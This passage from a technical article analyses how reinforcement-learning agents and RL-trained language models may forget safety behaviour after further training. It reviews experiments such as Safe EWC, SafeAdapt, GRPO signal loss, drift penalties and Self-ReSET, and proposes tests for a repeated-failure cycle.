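A simple example has two beakers, both at level 2, with the second twice as wide as the first. If a burst of training raises the first to 5 and then stops, liquid flows into the second until both stand at 3, so the weight has recovered two-thirds of the change. Training that pushes in the same direction for long enough raises the slow beakers too, so the old value gradually fades, whereas EWC would keep its saved value indefinitely.

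This design kept Cart-Pole agents stable without a replay buffer. Kaplanis and colleagues also switched agents between Cart-Pole and Catcher every 20,000 episodes, emptying the replay buffer at each switch. Ordinary agents learned Cart-Pole at first, but after training on Catcher they often failed to relearn it in the time available. Agents with the linked values relearned it quickly every time.

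However, the researchers measured relearning time, and an agent that relearns quickly can still drop the pole many times before it recovers the skill. The network in this test stored 30 values per weight and took 1.5 to 2 times as long to train. In early trials on Atari games, these agents struggled to match ordinary ones.

### Eight algorithms on three robots

Unlike the experiments above, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) set a safety rule and used three simulated robots to check whether the agent still followed it after a change.

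The first is a two-legged "cheetah" that earns reward for running but must stay below about 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps it loses or regains its front or back leg, for eight stages in all. The second is a four-legged "ant" that has a lower speed limit and loses two legs at a time. The third is a robot arm that closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three, with two million steps for each task. The arm must not tip a coffee mug that stands between it and its goal.

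The researchers ran eight algorithms with five random seeds each:

- PPO, with no protection.
- CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, which try to keep the average cost below a limit. CPO builds the limit into each update. The other two use an adjustable penalty, whose tendency to oscillate came up earlier.
- PPO with EWC, and PPO with experience replay, which are meant to prevent forgetting but ignore safety.
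- Safe EWC and Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC), the team's own attempts to do both.

Safe EWC subtracts a penalty from the reward, r′ = r − βC, where C is the cost of the step and β is 5. Depending on the task, C is either 1 for each step above the speed limit or the mug's tilt in degrees.

The table shows the total cost during training, averaged over visits to each task, and normalized forgetting. Normalized forgetting is the drop in an agent's reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by the amount the agent had improved on the task. A value of 0.5 means that the agent lost half of its improvement.

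| Algorithm | Cheetah: cost | Cheetah: forgetting | Ant: cost | Ant: forgetting | Mug: cost | Mug: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 0.242 | 9,181 | 0.022 | 112,210 | 89% |
| CPO | 496 | 0.588 | 886 | 0.303 | 68,818 | 85% |
| PPO-Lag | 831 | 0.284 | 1,010 | 0.001 | 55,758 | 12% |
| CPPO-PID | 577 | 0.242 | 801 | 0.013 | 18,057 | 1% |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 0.242 | 11,062 | 0.008 | 130,253 | 88% |
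| PPO with replay | 667 | 0.173 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.180 | 312 | 0.051 | 25,014 | 14% |
| CF-EWC | 6,294 | 0.221 | 11,209 | 0.006 | 126,259 | 79% |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on the cheetah and the ant. Its lead over CPO on the cheetah was small compared with the variation between runs and tasks (standard deviation 452 for Safe EWC and 110 for CPO). Its lead on the ant was much clearer.

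It's less clear that EWC caused the improvement. Adding EWC to PPO left forgetting on the cheetah unchanged at 0.242 and reduced the cost only slightly. The cost fell much more when the researchers also penalized unsafe steps, but they didn't test PPO with that penalty and without EWC, so the penalty alone might account for most of the improvement.

They did try adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results match those for PPO with EWC to the last digit. The researchers suggest that the cost term was too weak. A simpler explanation is that a recorded cost is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the network's weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient and has no effect on training.

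The forgetting figures also measure reward on the first two robots and completed tasks on the third, so an agent could score well by remembering how to run fast and dangerously. Only the cost shows whether it kept to the safety rule.

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas introduced Safe EWC in 2024. Their 2025 paper, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, describes how they chose its settings. They tried six values of λ between 0.5 and 100. All reduced forgetting, but higher values didn't always reduce it more, and they settled on 10. For β, they divided the highest reward by the highest cost, which gave 5. They also found that after milder changes, such as a different body weight or friction, one policy could handle all the conditions, so the agent needed no protection against forgetting.

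### Why protecting low-cost behaviour wasn't enough

CF-EWC changes the importance scores instead of the reward. It computes them by averaging over a sample of steps from the old task, dividing each step's contribution by c + 1, where c is the cost of that step. EWC then protects the weights behind safe behaviour more strongly than those behind unsafe behaviour. On all three robots, agents trained with CF-EWC still broke the safety rule about as often as those trained with PPO and ordinary EWC.

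One reason is that the method can only preserve safe behaviour that the agent already has. Speeding increased the reward and brought no penalty, so the agents learned to speed on the first task and had little safe behaviour to protect. Loosening a weight lets it change, but the reward still determines the direction, and here it favoured speed.

The cost of speeding is also always 0 or 1, so an unsafe step still counts half as much as a safe one. If the agent speeds throughout the sample, every importance score halves, which is the same as halving λ.

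*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in a physical robot arm. The arm was trained in a simulator to reach four targets, then adapted to one target at a time. When it learned only from reward, it sped up, overshot the targets and hit the safety limits on its joints, with or without EWC. When it also learned from a cost, it became safer. Adding EWC then preserved its performance on the other three targets but slowed adaptation. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) also warns that preserving an agent's performance does not necessarily keep the agent safe.

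### When the task changes but the rule doesn't

In the mug experiment, CPO's safety violations jumped when the task changed from closing the tap to pushing the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets the rule when the reward changes.

The first jump could have a cause other than forgetting. The arm had never reached for the button before, so it may not have learned to get past the mug on that path. The second jump is better evidence of forgetting, because by then the arm had trained on the button for two million steps.

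Safe EWC showed no such jump, but it completed only 14 per cent of tasks, compared with CPO's 85 per cent. An arm that seldom reaches its goal may seldom come near the mug, so the lack of a jump is weak evidence that it remembered the danger. The low success rate is probably due to the size of the penalty. A mug lying on its side has a cost of 90, so with β at 5 the arm loses 450 points at every step until the episode ends or it stands the mug up again. The easiest way for the arm to avoid this loss is to keep away from the mug.

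The speed-limited robots also broke the rule more often at the start of a stage, whichever method they used. Engineers should therefore expect the most failures just after a change. They can keep a Blocker in place and run the probe set more often until the agent has settled.

### Why replay ran out of memory

PPO with replay forgot the least on the cheetah, but it also earned only about a quarter of PPO's reward, so it had less to forget. A slow cheetah also rarely breaks a speed limit. On the other two robots, the arm and the ant, the program ran out of memory, which Coursey and colleagues attribute to the robots' larger states. A state is 17 numbers for the cheetah, 53 for the arm and 105 for the ant.

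A rough calculation suggests that this doesn't have to rule out replay. A million steps of the ant, with the states before and after each action, take up about 840 megabytes at four bytes per number. The researchers' computer had 256 gigabytes, so the program's design, or the number of runs sharing the computer, was probably part of the problem. A catastrophe buffer of 2,000 steps would take less than two megabytes. Camera images need far more space, so the limit is more serious for agents that learn from them.

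### Rehearsing safe choices

On-policy agents such as PPO can't easily learn from old rewards, but they can rehearse old choices. Wołczyk and colleagues store a set of states from earlier training, together with the probabilities that the old policy gave to each action. During new training, the program adds a loss for each stored state:

Σₐ π_old(a|s) · log [π_old(a|s) / π(a|s)]

The loss is zero while the new policy matches the old one and grows as the two diverge. If the old policy braked with probability 0.99 and the new one brakes with probability 0.5, the loss is about 0.64. The program doesn't need the old rewards, and it pushes the new policy back toward the old one before the agent has failed.

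When a robot arm had to complete four jobs in a row, agents trained with this kind of rehearsal finished all four in 80 per cent of attempts. Ordinary further training did no better than training from scratch. EWC helped, but other methods of preventing forgetting did consistently better. The team tested the method on skills rather than dangers. To help an agent remember a danger, engineers would fill the store with danger states in which the old policy chose safely.

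### Hard limits on the weights

A strong enough reward can outweigh EWC's penalty for changing weights. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces this penalty with fixed limits that no update can cross.

In the two-weight example, the car is safe as long as b rises by less than 3.2 and the other estimates at the bend don't change, because the estimated value of holding speed before the bend then stays below 5.4. Suppose the program limits the rise in b to 3. That estimate is then 5.2, and m can rise by 4.2 to supply the rest of the correction for the motorway. The car still brakes before the bend and learns everything it needs on the new road.

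For a real network, the program first lists every state that has at least one unsafe action. It then calculates a range for each weight, so that with any combination of weights within those ranges, the network selects a safe action in every listed state. If an update pushes a weight outside its range, the program moves it back to the edge.

The program proves that a choice is safe by checking the total probability of the safe actions. If M actions are safe, a total above M/(M + 1) is enough. For example, if three actions are safe and one is unsafe, the threshold is 0.75. When the total is above that, at least one safe action has a probability above 0.25 and the unsafe action has a probability below 0.25, so the agent's most probable action is safe.

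The researchers tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice. Ten agents learned one map, trained on a second with the holes in different places, and then returned to the first.

| Training on the second map | Dangerous states with a safe choice | Episodes without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 88% | 10% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% |
| Fixed limits | 100% | 100% |

In this direct test of forgotten danger, EWC preserved only part of what the agents had learned. A single wrong choice on the agent's route causes a fall, so right choices in 94 per cent of states can still mean that only 60 per cent of episodes pass without one. The spread of the results suggests that six of the ten agents always stayed safe and four always fell. Averaging over the probe set would have hidden these failures, which is another reason to track the set's worst state.

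All three groups learned the second map perfectly. On larger maps, the agents with fixed limits stayed safe on the old map but did slightly worse on the new one.

The guarantee covers only the old task, and only when the agent always takes its most probable action. The engineers must also list every dangerous state and its unsafe actions, which is possible for a small grid but not for a camera image. For larger networks, the calculated ranges may become so narrow that the agent can hardly learn anything new.

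## Whether language models trained by reinforcement learning forget dangers too

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate text, then often use reinforcement learning to make its answers more accurate or safer. The prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and a program or another model scores the finished answer. The catastrophe here is an unsafe answer, such as instructions for making a weapon.

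Language models could plausibly go through the same repeat-failure cycle. Like a DQN, a language model stores what it has learned in shared weights. Most reinforcement learning on language models is also on-policy, so a model that has stopped giving unsafe answers produces no new examples of them. But the similarity is limited, because a language model knows a great deal before reinforcement learning starts, and a training run may take a few thousand updates where a DQN takes millions. Some of this section relies on arithmetic or analogy, and only a few experiments measure whether safety survives further training.

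### When every answer is equally safe

A common training method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the comparison as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

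If all eight answers in a group are safe and earn a reward of 1, every A is zero and the comparison teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all eight are unsafe. If each answer has a chance f of being unsafe, the chance that a group of G answers contains both kinds is

1 − (1 − f)ᴳ − fᴳ

The table shows how many groups give no signal as failures become rarer.

| Unsafe answers | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 16 with no signal |
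|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Chen and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, prompts that a model nearly always answers unsafely. In their preliminary runs, half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe. The formula also applies to a model that is nearly always safe, but their experiments don't show whether such a model forgets.

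When a rare failure does appear in a group, it counts heavily. In a group of seven safe answers and one unsafe one, each safe answer gets an A of about 0.38 and the unsafe one gets −2.65. Raising the penalty doesn't change these values. If the unsafe answer gets a reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between the rewards, so A is still −2.65. A larger penalty failed to help DQNs once the penalized examples had left the buffer, but here it has no effect even when the unsafe answer is in the group.

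If a model drifts from 0.1 per cent unsafe answers to 10 per cent, the share of groups of eight that give a signal rises from under 1 per cent to 57 per cent. Training should therefore start to correct the drift before failures become common, as long as the dangerous prompts are still in the data. The result would probably be a low, persistent failure rate like the Pong agent's rather than a complete relapse.

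### Dropping prompts the model has solved

Groups without a signal waste computation, so a popular variant of GRPO called DAPO leaves them out of the update. This loses little, because those groups would not have taught the model anything and the program can return to the same prompt later, but removing the prompt itself is riskier.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes prompts in this way before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each harmful prompt several times, and another model grades the answers. The method discards prompts that the model already handles well, because they would give almost no training signal, and then favours prompts close to a chosen level of difficulty. This makes training more efficient. But if the model later starts to fail on a discarded prompt, only the similar prompts that remain can correct it. If the method discards every prompt about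 one kind of danger, training will not cover that danger, however unsafe the model becomes.

The closest direct evidence comes from the Arctic-SWE experiment, in which performance declined on dropped bug-fixing tasks. Those tasks tested a skill rather than safety, but the decline is still a good reason to keep testing a sample of the discarded safety prompts during training.

### The pull of a reference model

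Many training programs also penalize the model for drifting from a reference model, usually a copy saved before the run. They measure the drift with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. (The loss for rehearsing safe choices in the previous section is also a KL divergence.) The drift penalty still affects training when all the answers in a group earn the same reward.

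Whether the penalty protects safety depends on the reference model. If developers take a model that already refuses harmful requests and train it on mathematics, the reference is safe and the penalty helps to preserve the refusals. But if the model learns to refuse during the run itself, the reference is the earlier, less safe model, and the penalty pulls the new one back towards unsafe answers. On a prompt that the new model answers safely every time, the group comparison does not counteract this pull until unsafe answers reappear. Chen and colleagues apply their drift penalty only to harmless prompts, where the model's earlier behaviour is worth keeping.

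Some programs also reward variety, to keep the model exploring. If k is the weight of the drift penalty and h the weight of the variety bonus, Chen and colleagues show that, without a safety signal, the two together favour a policy proportional to

π_ref(answer) ^ (k / (k + h))

The exponent is below 1, so unlikely answers become more likely. Suppose the reference model answers safely 99 per cent of the time, there are only two possible answers, and the weights are equal. The exponent is then ½. The square roots of 0.99 and 0.01 are about 0.995 and 0.1, so the unsafe answer's share rises from 1 per cent to 0.1/1.095, or about 9 per cent. If the prompt were still in the training data, comparing answers within each group would start to counter this rise before it reached 9 per cent, because by then about half of all groups of eight would contain both kinds of answer. If the prompt were no longer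 in the data, there would be no such comparison to counter the rise.

The program computes a drift penalty on the prompts in the training data, so a run that uses only mathematics problems never measures drift on harmful requests. The penalty limits that drift only indirectly, by keeping the weights from changing much.

### Training on mathematics and code

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested whether reinforcement learning on mathematics or code makes models less safe. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. A separate classifier labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. Across six comparisons, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning. It rose by 24.75 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns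 to imitate written examples.

The individual results are less reassuring than the average. The table combines the five collections, weighting each by its number of prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| 7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
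| 32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| 7B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Math-7B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Math-7B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| 32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| 32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

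(7B and 32B mean 7 billion and 32 billion weights.) The average rate of harmful answers fell only because of the two runs that started from Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most of the prompts and so had little safety to lose. The rate rose in the other four runs. The Instruct models, which developers had already trained to respond to requests, are the most relevant to forgetting, and their rates rose by 0.6 to 4 points. Most of the 32B model's increase came from one collection, BeaverTails, on which its rate rose from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent.

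Reinforcement learning therefore did far less damage than supervised training of the same 32B model, but it may still have done some. The wording of the safety test could also explain the increases, without any forgetting. The test told the models to think step by step, in the same words as the mathematics training, so they may have treated harmful requests more like problems to solve. Cho and colleagues also used a drift penalty, though a weak one, with a weight of 0.001 for the 32B model.

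They offer a mathematical explanation for why safety should survive. In their analysis, ideal training makes each line of reasoning more or less likely according to how often it earns the reward. If success at the task is statistically independent of safety, the expected safety of the answers stays the same. If a user asks for a weapon, for example, no answer earns a mathematics reward, so training does not favour one answer over another.

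The theorem treats each prompt separately, as a Q-table treats each state. It describes what the reward favours, but not how an update on a mathematics problem affects answers to other prompts through the shared weights.

Other studies also report damage but are harder to apply to this question. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training a model to reason raised its harmfulness score from 16.7 to 60.4, but that training appears to have been supervised. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that training models to use search engines through reinforcement learning conflicts with their earlier instruction tuning.

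### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, without any drift penalty. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, with different settings, on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. They then tested older skills, including general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and writing code. Models trained by reinforcement learning improved at the new task and kept nearly all of their older skills, while supervised models that did equally well on the new task lost much more.

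Models forgot more the further they moved from their starting point, as measured by the KL divergence on the new task. This divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 per cent in a small image-recognition experiment. In that experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would move the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the size of the change seems to matter more than the training method.

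Reinforcement learning tends to make small changes to a model because it trains on answers the model already gives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this explanation and notes that supervised training instead uses examples from a target that may be far from the model's own behaviour. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to fresh examples. A model trained only on answers from its initial version forgot severely, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce the forgetting.

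This seems to contradict the parking experiment, in which the on-policy agent PPO forgot an old manoeuvre sooner than an agent with a replay buffer, but both results can be true. Learning from its own answers keeps a model close to where it started, but doesn't supply examples of a danger it no longer meets. A language model with a lot of earlier training may gain more from staying close to where it started than it loses from missing those examples, at least in a short run.

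None of the skills in *RL's Razor* involved refusing a harmful request, and developers who monitored only a model's average drift could easily miss a large increase in a rare failure. If the chance of answering a request unsafely rises tenfold, from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, the KL divergence is only about 0.007, roughly the same as when a 50 per cent chance falls to 44 per cent.

### Self-ReSET and its short memory

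Starting the model in a dangerous situation can restore the missing signal, as restarts can for a robot in a simulator. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, did this with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The method, published in May 2026, works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a prompt, and a separate guard model labels each token safe or unsafe. Two unsafe labels in a row count as a failure.
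2. The program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores the prompt and this opening in a buffer.
3. In later training, the model has to continue from the stored opening. It writes 16 continuations, and each one earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is safe. (For harmless prompts, the answer must also be helpful rather than a refusal.)

The program then compares the 16 rewards in the usual way. If a model fails on 1 per cent of ordinary attempts, only about 15 per cent of groups of 16 give a signal. If it recovers from an unsafe opening 80 per cent of the time, about 97 per cent of groups that start from such an opening give a signal.

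Zhang and colleagues tested recovery by making models continue from unsafe reasoning that they had written themselves. The table gives the percentage of safe final answers. DAPO is ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts, and RECAP is an earlier method that trains on a fixed set of unsafe openings.

| Model | Unsafe reasoning supplied | Before training | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
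| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | First 50 tokens | 13.7 | 31.3 | 38.9 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | All of it | 8.4 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | First 50 tokens | 7.5 | 56.6 | 60.4 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | All of it | 2.8 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

The trained models also resisted more attempts to trick them into unsafe answers, and their mathematics scores held up. Training made the models much better at recovering, but the design of the buffer gives some reason to doubt that they would remember how to do it.

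The buffer holds only 256 openings and discards the oldest when it is full. Early in training, many common failures could therefore push out a rare one before the program has used it. Later, the buffer is more likely to run empty, because fewer failures supply fewer new openings and the program keeps no old ones in reserve as reminders. The program takes openings from the buffer first and returns to ordinary prompts only when none are left, so an opening presumably leaves the buffer once the program has used it. Each batch has 64 prompts with 16 answers each, and about half of the answers are to harmful requests. If one in 1,000 of those answers goes wrong, ordinary prompts yield only about one new opening every two batches.

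Zhang and colleagues discard old openings because a model learns best from mistakes that resemble its current ones. The RECAP comparison partly supports this. For the 7B model, RECAP's unsafe openings to harmful prompts came from that same model before training, so they were similar to a permanent store of early failures. They taught recovery much less well than fresh openings did. But RECAP also cut its openings at a fixed length instead of at the first unsafe token, so age may not explain the whole difference. And a permanent store might still keep a model from losing a skill, even if it is poor for teaching that skill.

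The study does not test a larger buffer or track what happens to recovery during later training. The main runs made three passes through 3,000 prompts, or about 140 batches of ordinary prompts, and may have been too short to show forgetting. A direct test would train two copies of the model on mathematics, one with the existing buffer and one with a buffer that permanently reserves a few places for each kind of danger, and then compare how well they still recover.

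A permanent store would still depend on the guard model to flag unsafe reasoning. In a check on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, about 94 per cent of the model's flags were correct, but it missed roughly a third of the unsafe pieces. If it consistently misses one kind of danger, the store will not retain examples of that danger under any storage rule.

### What DeepSearch replays

In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) train a model on mathematics with a replay buffer, which they say prevents catastrophic forgetting of solved problems. Although the buffer stores correct solutions where a catastrophe buffer stores catastrophes, it doesn't rehearse what the model has mastered.

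The program starts with difficult problems and searches many lines of reasoning for a correct solution to each. After each round of training, the model tries every remaining problem four times, and the program removes any that the model solved at least once. If the model failed all four times on a problem for which the search found a solution, the program stores that solution and includes it alongside fresh attempts in the next round.

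The program removes a problem from the training data if any of the model's four attempts succeeds, so a problem that the model solves only 20 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of being removed. Over five rounds, the pool shrank from 13,658 problems to 8,723. The program retests only the problems still in the pool, so it would not detect if the model forgot how to solve a removed one.

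The stored solutions fix a different problem, which arises when every new attempt fails. Adding one correct solution gives the program something to compare the failures with. Safety training could try the reverse by adding a stored unsafe answer to a group of safe ones. The comparison would give a signal again, but the stored answer might be so unlike the model's current answers that learning to avoid it would change little. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

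Their model averaged 62.95 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.70 per cent for the model they started from. The experiments don't separate the effect of replay from that of the search, and the benchmarks don't measure performance on the discarded problems. The result is therefore evidence for the method as a whole, but almost no evidence about whether replay prevents forgetting.

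### The missing demonstration

None of these experiments follows a language model through the full repeat-failure cycle. Cho and colleagues came closest to observing the forgetting stage when they measured increases in harmful answers. But they tested each model only before and after the new training, and that training gave the models no chance to relearn what they had lost.

Researchers could look for the cycle by training a model to refuse one kind of dangerous request until failures were rare, then training it only on mathematics. At every checkpoint, they would test the model on a probe set of these requests, sampling enough answers to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If failures returned, they would put the requests back into training until the model refused them again, then remove them a second time. As in the branching experiment, a control copy would keep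 a few of these requests in its training throughout.
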